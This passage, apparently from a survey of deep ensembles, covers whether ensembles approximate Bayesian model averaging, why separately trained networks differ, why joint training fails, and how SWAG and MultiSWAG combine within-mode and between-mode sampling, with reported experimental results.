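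Masegosa proved that the distribution minimising E_ρ[L(w)] − V(ρ) gives an average at least as good as the best single network, and exactly as good if the model is right. The Bayes posterior is therefore not necessarily the best distribution to average over when the model is wrong, even with unlimited data. The theorem does not show that the new method beats the posterior on every finite dataset, because reducing an upper bound on the loss does not always reduce the loss itself. It also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data.

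Masegosa tested the idea on small networks with 20 hidden units, which either classified images or predicted the lower half of an image from the upper half. The members of each ensemble started from identical weights and trained on the same batches, so only the variance term could make them differ. These ensembles had a lower test NLL than a single MAP network, so the term can create useful variety, but starting the members from different random weights already provides some variety without it.

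Ortega and colleagues made the fairer comparison by training ensembles of four networks from random starts, either separately as usual or jointly by minimising the second-order bound. Joint training gave more diverse and better ensembles for a small network that predicted wine quality and for LeNet5, a small early image classifier. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it added little diversity, and the ensembles were either no better than ordinary ones or worse.

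The variance term has almost no effect on ResNet-20's training because the network fits its training data almost perfectly. If every member gives the true label of a training image a probability between 0.99 and 1, the variance can't exceed 0.005² = 0.000025. The members can still disagree on test images, where disagreement matters. For large networks, the theory helps to explain why diversity is valuable, but random starts provide it at least as well as the method derived from the bound.

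### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Researchers disagree about whether the success of deep ensembles is evidence for Bayesian averaging. Early studies compared deep ensembles with Bayesian methods as competing approaches, and many people concluded from the results that Bayesian methods did not work well in deep learning. Wilson and Izmailov argue instead that deep ensembles do well partly because they are closer to the true Bayesian model average than many methods labeled Bayesian.

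This argument treats the Bayesian model average as an integral to estimate from a few points. A network may have millions of weights, but in practice we can usually evaluate only about 10 to 100 settings of them. These settings should lie in regions that hold a lot of posterior probability, and they should give different predictions, since a second network that predicts the same as the first adds almost nothing to the estimate. Separate training runs tend to find such settings. Random samples from the posterior may be less efficient, because a small sample can contain several networks that predict nearly the same thing.

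The optimality proof supports part of this view. If its assumptions hold, any forecast's expected log loss exceeds the BMA's by the forecast's KL divergence from the BMA, regardless of how the forecast was made. The ensemble in the toy case is closer to the BMA than the MAP solution is, though it does not equal the BMA. Many methods accepted as Bayesian also use crude approximations. The Laplace approximation, for example, describes only one peak of the posterior.

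Equal weights are a weak point in the argument. If the first network in the toy case had a posterior probability of 0.99 instead of 0.75, the BMA would be 0.896. The MAP solution's expected NLL would be 0.0001 above the BMA's, while the ensemble's would be 0.11 above. Wilson and Izmailov reply that different SGD solutions have similar losses and similar surroundings, so their weights should be nearly equal. But similar losses are not enough to justify equal weights, because modes with the same training loss can differ enormously in posterior probability.

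Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what an ensemble samples instead, assuming that training follows the gradient in very small steps and that the minima are separate points. Each member then reaches a given minimum with a probability equal to the share of random starts that fall in its basin, regardless of the minimum's depth or the posterior probability around it.

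The share of ensemble members that end at each minimum depends on how their starting weights are drawn. Suppose a network has one weight and two minima whose basins meet at w = 1, and the starting weight is Gaussian with mean zero. With a standard deviation of 1, 84% of runs end at the left minimum. With a standard deviation of 2, only 69% do, although the posterior is the same. Adding more members makes these shares more precise but does not bring them closer to the posterior probabilities. Even an infinite ensemble would consist entirely of points at the minima, whereas the posterior spreads around them. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

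Wilson and Izmailov concede that deep ensembles don't converge to the posterior as they gain members, but point out that the Laplace approximation and most variational methods don't either. (Variational methods fit a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior.) This is a good reply to anyone who calls those methods Bayesian and ensembles non-Bayesian. It doesn't show that a particular ensemble is close to the Bayesian model average (BMA), so researchers have to measure how close it is. McAfee and Barnes take a reasonable middle position, calling deep ensembles a discrete approximation to a BMA but not Bayesian in the classical sense.

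### Very wide networks

In one special case, the mathematics can compare an ensemble with a posterior exactly. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, its random initial outputs follow a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Training with squared error also becomes simple enough to solve. With a single training example (x₁, y₁), a network that starts as the function f₀ ends with the prediction

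f(x) = f₀(x) + r[y₁ − f₀(x₁)], where r = Θ(x,x₁)/Θ(x₁,x₁)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. A Bayesian would replace r with K(x,x₁)/K(x₁,x₁), where K is the covariance of the initial outputs. Suppose the initial outputs for x and x₁ each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and r = 0.3. The ensemble's predictions then have mean 0.3y₁ and variance 1 − 2(0.3)(0.5) + 0.3² = 0.79. The Bayesian prediction has mean 0.5y₁ and variance 0.75.

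Earlier work showed that a trained ensemble of infinitely wide networks matches a Bayesian posterior only if K, the covariance of the networks' initial outputs, is a multiple of Θ, the neural tangent kernel. Ordinary training does not meet this condition, so even an infinite ensemble of such networks does not sample from a posterior. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, build on this result by adding an untrained random function to each member, so that the covariance of the initial outputs becomes Θ. The members are then exact posterior samples in the infinite-width limit. Ensembles of finite-width networks with this change beat standard ones in some tests on unfamiliar data.

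*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restates the negative result and obtains posterior samples in another way. A network is trained to imitate a specially constructed random network, and the trained network's errors have the same spread as the posterior. Both results rely on a limit in which the hidden layers do not learn new features, so they are weaker evidence about the networks people use.

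### Making ensembles converge to the posterior

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, changed the training of ordinary networks so that an ensemble would converge to the posterior. To turn a cloud of points into a sample from the posterior, we can move each point in the direction

∇ ln p(w|D) − ∇ ln c(w)

where c(w) is the density of the cloud at w. The first part moves the point towards higher posterior density, as ordinary training does. The second moves it away from crowded areas. The two cancel everywhere once the cloud has the same density as the posterior.

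Since c(w) is unknown, D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it from the positions of the other members, using a function k(wᵢ,wⱼ) that shrinks as two members move apart. In the simplest version, member i moves in the direction

∇ ln p(wᵢ|D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ,wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ,wⱼ)

The estimate becomes exact, and the ensemble converges to the posterior, only as the number of members goes to infinity. Pushing the members' weights apart can also be pointless, because two distant weight settings may be the same network with its units relabelled. A second version therefore pushes apart the members' predictions on a batch of training inputs.

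The gains on real images were small. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, accuracy rose from 91.1% for a plain ensemble to 91.3% for the best repulsive one. On CIFAR-10, the best method that repelled weights raised accuracy from 85.6% to 85.9% and barely changed NLL. The methods that repelled predictions made the members more diverse, but they lowered accuracy to 84.8–84.9% and worsened NLL.

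Wild and colleagues found no consistent gain either. They compared plain ensembles with two kinds that have the right limit, one that adds random noise to training and one that adds both noise and repulsion. The version with only noise converges to the Bayes posterior if its settings match Bayes' rule. Across eight standard regression datasets, plain ensembles had the lowest test NLL on three, those with only noise on three, and those with noise and repulsion on two.

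They attribute this to practical ensembles having far fewer members than the loss surface has minima. They illustrated this with a function that has 2,000 equally deep minima and ensembles of 20 members. Each member reached the same minimum under all three methods, and 16 of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. Repulsion had little effect on members that were already far apart, and noise only moved them around within their own basins. The corrections would matter if an ensemble had enough members or enough time to move between basins, but practical ensembles have too few members and too little time.

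## Do separately trained networks learn different functions?

Averaging can help only if the networks make different predictions, as separately trained networks do. Methods that need less computation might produce the same variety, such as saving a network at several stages of a single training run or randomly changing its trained weights. In 2019, Fort and colleagues compared these methods with separate training runs.

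### Predictions within a run and between runs

Fort and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of test images that two networks label differently. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network, a medium one, and a ResNet-20, which reached test accuracies of 64%, 71%, and 90%, respectively. They repeated some of the experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

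Networks saved at different stages of one run had similar weights and mostly gave the same labels. Networks from separate runs differed in their labels, and every pair of runs disagreed by roughly the same amount, so there was no sign that several runs had learned the same function. Their weight vectors were also almost at right angles to each other, but that alone is weak evidence of different functions, because reordering a network's units also turns its weight vector without changing its function.

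The researchers also made new networks from a finished one in four ways:

- They moved the weights some distance in a random direction.
- They used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units.
- They recorded the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last steps of training, and drew every weight independently from a Gaussian with those values (a diagonal Gaussian).
- They drew the weights from a Gaussian that varies only along the few directions in which the weights had moved most (a low-rank Gaussian).

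These methods stand in for single-mode approximations of the posterior. The networks they produced could be far from the original network in weight space but still made similar predictions to it.

The difference was large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then tested them on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. These photographs fit none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a good model should be unsure. For each method, they took five networks and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their predictions. This measure adds up the KL divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction, and is zero if all five agree.

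| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Stages of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Networks from separate runs differed from each other 2.5 times as much as networks from different stages of one run, and 11 times as much as networks sampled from the diagonal Gaussian. The more similar networks, from one run or from the Gaussian, could do little to correct each other, because if five networks make nearly the same overconfident prediction, their average is overconfident too.

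### Disagreement at a given accuracy

Making a network worse easily makes it disagree more with other networks, since one that guesses at random disagrees with almost any other. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each network's disagreement with a reference network against its own accuracy. They divided the disagreement by the network's error rate, because a network that makes more errors has more opportunities to disagree.

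They added two curves for comparison. The upper curve shows the disagreement between networks whose errors are independent. If the reference network has accuracy a*, the other has accuracy a, and there are C classes, it is

d = a*(1 − a) + (1 − a*)a + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover images that exactly one network gets right. The last term covers images that both get wrong but label differently. For two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, d is 0.189.

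The lower curve shows what happens if the second network is just the reference network with a random share of its labels changed:

d = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

This is zero if the two accuracies are equal. With a reference accuracy of 90%, the changes must bring accuracy down to 80% to produce a disagreement of only 0.11. (Neither curve is a strict limit. Two networks with 90% accuracy and no errors in common would disagree on 20% of images.)

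For samples taken around one solution, disagreement rose mainly because accuracy fell. Separate runs disagreed more without losing accuracy, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. Their disagreement was still below the upper curve, so the runs shared many errors. The overlap was also large among D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, which had 75.9% accuracy on 1,000 classes. If their errors were independent, two of these networks would disagree on 42% of images, but they disagreed on only 16%.

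### Starting weights, data order and local sampling

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Either change made predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more. The order had a greater effect at high learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. Even with the same starting weights and batches, two runs on a graphics processor ended with slightly different predictions, though such runs were identical on Google's TPU chips.

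They also tested cyclical stochastic-gradient sampling, a method designed to find several modes in one run. It repeatedly raises the learning rate so the network can leave its current mode, then lowers it so the network settles again. Using the method's original code, they trained ResNet-18 for three cycles of 50 passes through the data. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles varied less than networks from separate starts. The cycles still produced considerable variety, though, and the comparison rests on only four experiments for each dataset.

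Replacing each ensemble member with an average over ten samples drawn around it improved accuracy and Brier scores on both ordinary and corrupted images. Training more members helped more than sampling around one. Local averaging helped less when ordinary training had already found a good point within its mode.

These experiments show that separate runs learn different functions, but they don't explain why. The runs use the same data and architecture and usually reach almost the same accuracy.

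### Several sufficient features for each class

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, proposed that images often contain several features that are each enough to identify the class. They call such data multi-view. For example, a car may be recognisable from its wheels, its headlights or its windows. A network can fit the training set after learning only some of these features, and its random starting weights determine which ones.

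Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each, such as cars (wheels and headlights) and cats (eyes and ears). Both car features are visible in 80% of car photographs, only the wheels in 10%, and only the headlights in the other 10%. Every car photograph also contains one cat feature at a tenth of its normal strength, because a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. Cat photographs follow the same pattern.

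At the start of training, one car feature happens to match the network's random weights better than the other, so the network learns it first. Suppose this feature is the wheels. The network soon correctly labels the 90% of car photographs that show either both features or only wheels. Once it is confident about a photograph, that photograph contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The weights then change mainly in response to the photographs without wheels, but there are too few of these for the network to learn headlights, so it memorises their random noise instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at about 90% because the memorised noise doesn't help the network classify new photographs.

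A network from another run may learn to detect headlights. Suppose a new photograph shows a car's headlights but not its wheels, along with a faint trace of a cat's eye. A network that detects wheels and eyes scores "car" 0 and "cat" 0.1, so it is wrong. A network that detects headlights and eyes scores "car" 1 and "cat" 0.1. Averaging the two gives 0.5 for "car" and 0.1 for "cat", so the ensemble is right. If each run is equally likely to learn either car feature, the probability that all M networks learn the same one is 2^(1−M), which is one in 16 for five networks and one in 512 for ten.

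The formal theorems make the same argument for a large number of classes, k. They rest on these assumptions:

- Each class has two features, and all the features are at right angles to one another.
- An image consists of k² patches. A few carry features, and all contain random noise and weak traces of other features.
- A share 1 − μ of the images show both features of their class strongly. The remaining share, μ, show only one strongly.
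- Features of other classes can also appear, but more weakly, and no labels are wrong.
- The network has two layers and a smoothed version of the ReLU function, and it trains by gradient descent from Gaussian random weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a single network almost certainly fits every training example and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, where μ is the fraction of images that show only one of their class's two features. The network learns only one feature for nearly every class, so it fails on the half of these images that show the other. Averaging a modest number of networks reduces the error to at most 0.001μ. The theorem therefore explains why networks with perfect training accuracy and nearly equal test accuracy can still predict better when averaged.

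The theorem predicts much too large an improvement, though. Averaging ten ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 lowered the error rate from 28.3% to 23.2%, an 18% reduction, whereas the theorem predicts a reduction of more than 99%. Real networks also make many of the same errors, and almost nothing in the theorem's idealised data would cause shared errors. The proof covers only accuracy, not NLL.

### When the features are fixed in advance

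An older explanation is that an ensemble simply has more features to work with. This holds for models that do not learn their features. If training barely moves the weights, a network with starting weights w₀ behaves approximately like

f(x,w) ≈ f(x,w₀) + (w − w₀)·∇f(x,w₀)

In the neural tangent kernel approximation, the random start w₀ fixes a list of features, the gradient ∇f(x,w₀), and training changes only how the network combines them. The approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, where ensembles can be compared with posteriors. Each new random start gives different features, so averaging several models helps.

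If that were the whole explanation, adding the models together and training the sum as one large model should work at least as well as averaging them, since the large model has all the features and can combine them freely. Allen-Zhu and Li tried this with fixed-feature models and with ordinary networks. The table gives test accuracy. The single-model figure is the best of ten for the fixed-feature models and the mean for the ordinary networks.

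| Model | Dataset | Single | Average of ten | Ten trained as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| Fixed features | CIFAR-100 | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 95.0% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% |

Training the sum of several models as one model beat averaging separately trained ones when the features were fixed. With ordinary networks, the jointly trained sum did worse than a single network, except for some wider ResNets, where it did slightly better but never as well as the average. The benefit of a deep ensemble therefore depends on training its members separately. This fits the multi-view account, because a sum trained as one model can stop learning once one feature per class is enough to fit the data, just as a single network can.

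Two further experiments bear on whether the structure of the data matters. In the first, Allen-Zhu and Li generated artificial inputs from Gaussian distributions, with no multi-view structure, and labelled them with various functions. Networks with different seeds varied more in accuracy than they do on CIFAR, yet averaging them generally did not improve accuracy. In one typical case a single network scored 92.1% and the ensemble 91.7%. Different random starts are therefore not sufficient for a gain in accuracy. (The NLL must still improve on the members' mean, because of Jensen's inequality.)

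The second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers took the output of a middle layer of a trained ResNet and trained new networks on only some of its channels. In one design on CIFAR-100, using an eighth of the channels lowered the accuracy of single networks from 76.1% to 69.2%, but that of an ensemble only from 79.6% to 78.2%. They took this as strong evidence that the channels contain several sufficient views, which an ensemble can collect. But when they averaged every eight channels into one, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 72.9%, almost as large a drop as that of the single networks. In the widest design, all the drops were small. The results are compatible with the theory, but they don't rule out other explanations.

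### Features that one training run leaves out

If a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, the missing ones should become noticeable when the task changes. Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested this in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* by combining the features of several networks instead of averaging their predictions. They used the outputs of each network's last hidden layer as its features, concatenated them, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

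If training found the best possible features, combining networks would not improve predictions on the original task. Let C(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can achieve with the set of features Φ. Extra features can't raise this loss, because the classifier can ignore them, so C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) ≤ C(Φ₁). If Φ₁ is already the best possible set, extra features can't lower the loss either, and the two sides are equal. Averaging the classifiers from two such runs would therefore not lower the expected loss. Real training uses a finite sample and doesn't find the best possible features, so ensembles still help. The argument also applies only to the data distribution used in training. Two sets of features that are equally good for that distribution can differ greatly in value for another.

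Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They then kept the networks' weights fixed and fitted linear classifiers for other datasets, including iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plant and animal species.

| Networks | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One, twice as wide | 94 | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
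| Four, trained as one | 94 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four, trained separately | 94 | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten, trained separately | 235 | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

On ImageNet, joining four separately trained networks raised accuracy by 2.6 points over a single network. On iNaturalist, joining four raised it by 8.6 points and joining ten by 11.7. The separate runs had therefore learned different features, most of which made little difference on ImageNet. Four networks trained together as one did worse than four trained separately, although the architecture was the same. When networks were trained together, one of them contributed nearly all of the accuracy, and their individual accuracies on ImageNet differed by as much as 73 points.

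Ordinary regularisation seems to contribute to the loss of features. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. But a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 built on its features reached only 29.2%, compared with 49.7% when the features came from the network trained without weight decay. A penalty on the weights removes features that the network doesn't need for its original task, including some that would have been useful for other tasks.

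Some of the missing features do appear during training and later vanish. Zhang and Bottou saved five networks from one run with a high learning rate and joined their features. For classifying new kinds of object from one or five examples each, the joined features did about as well as those from five separate runs and much better than the best of the five saved networks. Two networks can use partly different features and still agree on labels for the original classes, which may be why Fort and colleagues, who compared predicted labels for those classes, found that stages of one run make similar predictions. The high learning rate may also have made the stages of Zhang and Bottou's run differ more than usual.

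Combining separately trained networks can also make accuracy depend less on chance. In a test on tumour images from a hospital that supplied no training data, classifiers built on the features of one network had a mean accuracy of 67%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between repetitions. Classifiers built on the features of 20 networks had a mean accuracy of 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

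### When every run learns the same feature

Random starts produce variety only if different features have a reasonable chance of being learned first. Yunis examined a dataset in which they do not. Each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 beside a photograph of a car or truck. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. In earlier experiments with this dataset, every network relied entirely on the digit because it is much simpler to recognise than the vehicle. Larger networks and ensembles did the same.

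Yunis obtained different functions by training a series of networks and preventing each one from reusing the main features of its predecessors. After a round of training, a singular value decomposition finds the directions in the input of each weight matrix to which that matrix responds most strongly. The method stores the top three directions as columns of a matrix V. In later rounds, it replaces each gradient G with

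G(I − VVᵀ)

This removes the part of the update that lies along the stored directions. The first networks got nearly every image wrong when Yunis exchanged the 0s and 1s, but exchanging the cars and trucks made no difference. In later rounds, exchanging the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of the images, so those networks had learned to use the vehicles. The later networks were less accurate, because the vehicles are harder to tell apart than the digits.

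The method did not work nearly as well on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and used their joined features to classify CIFAR-100. Ensembles with ordinary random starts reached 29.8% accuracy, and those with blocked directions reached 30.4%. A network can avoid the stored directions and still compute much the same features, for instance by rearranging its units. Yunis then penalised similarity between the networks' features directly, by comparing which images each network's hidden layers represented similarly. This raised accuracy to 35.7%.

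None of the methods clearly beat random starts for language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Random starts gave a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 7.68 nats per token. The alternatives scored between 7.65 and 7.72, and these differences were about as large as the variation between repetitions. They included the similarity penalty, rewards for disagreement, and extra weight on tokens that earlier models had predicted badly. The similarity penalty made the hidden layers look different, but the gradients of the prediction loss remained similar, which suggests that the models' behaviour had hardly changed. The models were very weak on the test text, where an NLL of 7.68 is equivalent to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens. The result may therefore not apply to capable language models.

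Yunis discusses these results alongside recent studies that reach different conclusions. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) extended the joined-network experiments and found that smaller separate networks still transferred better than one large network that used the same amount of computation. Mandal and colleagues (2026), however, found that improving the training of individual members gave stronger results than adding more members.

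### Rewarding disagreement during training

If differences between members are useful, it seems natural to reward them during training. One way is to choose a number β and minimise

mean NLL of the members − β × (mean NLL of the members − NLL of their average)

The expression in brackets is the gain from averaging. Setting β = 0 gives an ordinary deep ensemble. A positive β encourages disagreement and a negative β discourages it. At β = 1, the mean NLL cancels and training minimises the NLL of the averaged prediction.

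Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with this objective and three related ones, using four image datasets and networks of several sizes. Encouraging disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 tests with small networks. In 134 tests with large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. Discouraging disagreement lowered accuracy in 56% of tests with small networks, but accuracy was as good or better in 74% of tests with large ones.

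On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training. Encouraging the networks to disagree lowered this to 71.1% at β = 0.5 and 70.2% at β = 0.9. Mildly discouraging disagreement (β = −0.1) gave 71.4%.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of confident, correct predictions. Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99, so the average has an NLL of 0.01. They can disagree more only if at least one of them becomes less accurate. If one drops to 0.79, the average falls to 0.89 and its NLL rises to 0.12. Large networks make many such predictions, and nobody can tell during training which test images they will get wrong. The reward increased disagreement most on images that an ordinary ensemble mostly labelled correctly already. Small networks make more uncertain and mistaken predictions, which leaves more room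 for useful disagreement.

If this explanation is right, encouraging disagreement should do less harm in regression, where networks predict quantities and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues checked this and found that large regression ensembles did benefit. The explanation does not cover why discouraging disagreement is harmless or even helpful for large classifiers. Abe and colleagues suggest that discouraging disagreement reduces random variation between networks, much as making them larger does, but they have not tested this. Their findings also fit those of Ortega and colleagues, whose variance term helped small networks but not ResNet-20.

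### Training the ensemble as one model

When β = 1, joint training minimises the same loss people use to judge the ensemble. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared this with separate training on ImageNet, using eight kinds of network and ensembles of three to ten members. Separate training was more accurate in every comparison, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

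The cause, which they call learner collusion, is easiest to see in regression. Suppose the true answer is 11 and two members both predict 10. Each has a squared error of 1, and so does their average. If one member shifts its prediction up by 5 and the other shifts down by 5, they predict 15 and 5. Their average is still 10, with an error of 1, but the members' mean squared error has risen from 1 to 26 and their variance from 0 to 25. The joint loss does not change, so training does not discourage such shifts. The members appear diverse, but they have learned nothing different about the problem. With β above 1, the shifts would lower the loss, and larger shifts would lower it further, without limit.

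Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of these shifts in four regression datasets:

- As β approached 1, the variance between members rose sharply, often far above the squared error of the ensemble.
- Subtracting a constant from each member, chosen so that the average stayed the same, typically removed about half of the variance at β = 1. Much of the apparent diversity was therefore a fixed offset that had nothing to do with the inputs.
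- Removing some members at random damaged jointly trained ensembles much more than others, as one would expect if the members were cancelling each other's errors.

For image classifiers, joint training also produced a larger gap between training and test loss. Members that cancel each other's errors on the training data may not do so on new data. The harm usually appeared only as β approached 1, so moderate values can still help regression ensembles. Jeffares and colleagues leave open whether partial joint training could be useful, but recommend separate training as the default.

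### Diversity from different architectures

Mixing architectures can increase variety without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles of four members with similar performance, using 31 kinds of network for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture.

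Ensembles of the most accurate networks had a lower loss than ensembles of weaker networks, even though the accurate networks made very similar predictions and the weaker ones disagreed much more. With decision trees, by contrast, the most diverse ensembles did best. Someone choosing from a collection of trained neural networks should therefore look for accuracy first, and use differences between architectures to choose among networks of similar quality.

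## Is it better to cover several modes or to describe one well?

A deep ensemble takes one network from each mode it finds. Other methods take many networks from around a single mode. The Bayesian model average includes variation both between and within modes, because the posterior has many modes and each has some width. Anyone with limited compute has to divide it between finding new modes and sampling around the ones already found.

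### How each method chooses its networks

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) describes all these methods as ways of choosing a distribution q over the weights and averaging the predictions of networks drawn from it. In a deep ensemble, q puts equal probability on each trained network, while in a single-mode approximation it spreads probability around one solution.

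Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian and trains the means and standard deviations so that the resulting distribution, q, minimises KL(q, p(w|D)). As with the PAC-Bayes bound, this means lowering the average training loss of networks drawn from q, with a penalty for moving q away from the prior. The divergence is very large if q gives much probability to weights that have almost none under the posterior. A Gaussian wide enough to reach two modes would cover the high-loss region between them, so q usually covers only one mode. Treating the weights as independent also makes q too narrow. If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the best independent Gaussians have a variance of only 0.19.

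Monte Carlo dropout trains a network with dropout, keeps switching off random units when predicting, and averages several predictions. Each prediction comes from the smaller network formed by the remaining units, and all these smaller networks share one set of trained weights.

The Laplace approximation draws networks from a Gaussian centred on a trained solution, with the inverse Hessian as its covariance. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers often apply the method only to the last layer and keep the other weights fixed.

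Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses the later part of training. A constant learning rate keeps the weights moving around a basin, and SWA averages the positions they pass through. Averaging weights works in this case because the positions come from one run, so the hidden units stay in the same order. SWA-Gaussian (SWAG) also records how the weights vary and fits a Gaussian to them. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, used this version:

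1. Start from a trained network, continue SGD at a constant learning rate, and record the weights θₘ after each pass m through the data.
2. Keep a running mean of the weights, θ̄ ← θ̄ + (θₘ − θ̄)/m, and another of their squares, s ← s + (θₘ² − s)/m.
3. After M passes, compute the variance of each weight, s − θ̄². These variances form the diagonal matrix Σ_diag.
4. Take the last R records and compute their deviations dⱼ from their own mean. The low-rank covariance is Σ_low = Σⱼ dⱼdⱼᵀ/(R − 1).
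5. Draw networks from a Gaussian with mean θ̄ and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low).

The algorithm never has to write out the full covariance matrix. To draw a network, it computes

w = θ̄ + √(Σ_diag/2) z + Σⱼ uⱼdⱼ/√(2(R − 1))

where z and the uⱼ are independent standard Gaussian numbers.

Suppose a network has two weights, and four passes leave them at (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.0, 2.0). The SWA solution is their average, (1.0, 2.0). Each weight has a variance of 0.020 in Σ_diag and 0.027 in Σ_low, which SWAG averages to 0.023. The two weights move in opposite directions, so their correlation is −1 in the low-rank part and −0.57 after averaging with the diagonal part. Mean-field variational inference would leave out this correlation.

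MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed, runs SWAG from K random starts and gives the resulting Gaussians equal weight:

q(w) = (1/K) Σ N(w; θ̄ₖ, Cₖ), with k running from 1 to K

Here θ̄ₖ and Cₖ are the mean and covariance from run k. If the covariances shrink to zero, only the K SWA solutions remain. Wilson and Izmailov call an ensemble of these solutions MultiSWA.

### The case for combining both

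Wilson and Izmailov first tested which approximation comes closest to the Bayesian model average. They used a problem small enough to compute that average almost exactly, with 120 training points and a network with three hidden layers of ten units each. They estimated the average with 200 HMC chains of 2,000 steps each. They then compared this estimate with a deep ensemble of 50 networks and with mean-field variational inference, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one predictive distribution into another.

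The ensemble came closer to the reference than the variational fit did. In the gaps between clusters of data, the ensemble's uncertainty resembled the reference's, while the variational fit was far too confident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but drawing more samples from the variational fit made little difference because they all came from one basin.

The design may have favoured the ensemble somewhat. Every HMC chain started from a network already trained with SGD, so the reference began at the kind of solution that ensemble members reach. The experiment also measured how close each method came to the Bayesian average, not how well it predicted. The reference used a noise standard deviation of 0.02, while the data had 0.1, so even a perfect match would not have given the best predictions.

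Their next test did measure the quality of predictions, using PreResNet-20 networks (a variant of ResNet-20) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. MultiSWAG, which drew 20 networks from each SWAG Gaussian, had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs, especially when there were few runs or the corruption was severe. But with ten runs, MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks and the deep ensemble only ten. MultiSWA used one network per run and also beat the deep ensemble, so part of the improvement came from better centres for the Gaussians rather than from sampling around them.

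The third experiment was about double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as a network gets larger, rises around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Wilson and Izmailov trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, with the original labels and with 10% or 20% of the labels shuffled. Single networks showed double descent, most clearly with shuffled labels. SWAG reduced the effect, and MultiSWAG removed it, with both error and NLL falling steadily as width increased. MultiSWAG averaged 100 networks from five runs, or 200 from ten runs when 20% of the labels were shuffled.

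SWAG alone still showed clear double descent with 20% shuffled labels, so covering several modes mattered. But the comparison did not include a plain deep ensemble, which might have removed it too. Wilson and Izmailov also cite work showing that carefully tuned weight decay can reduce double descent in a single network.

### How many ensemble members is a method worth?

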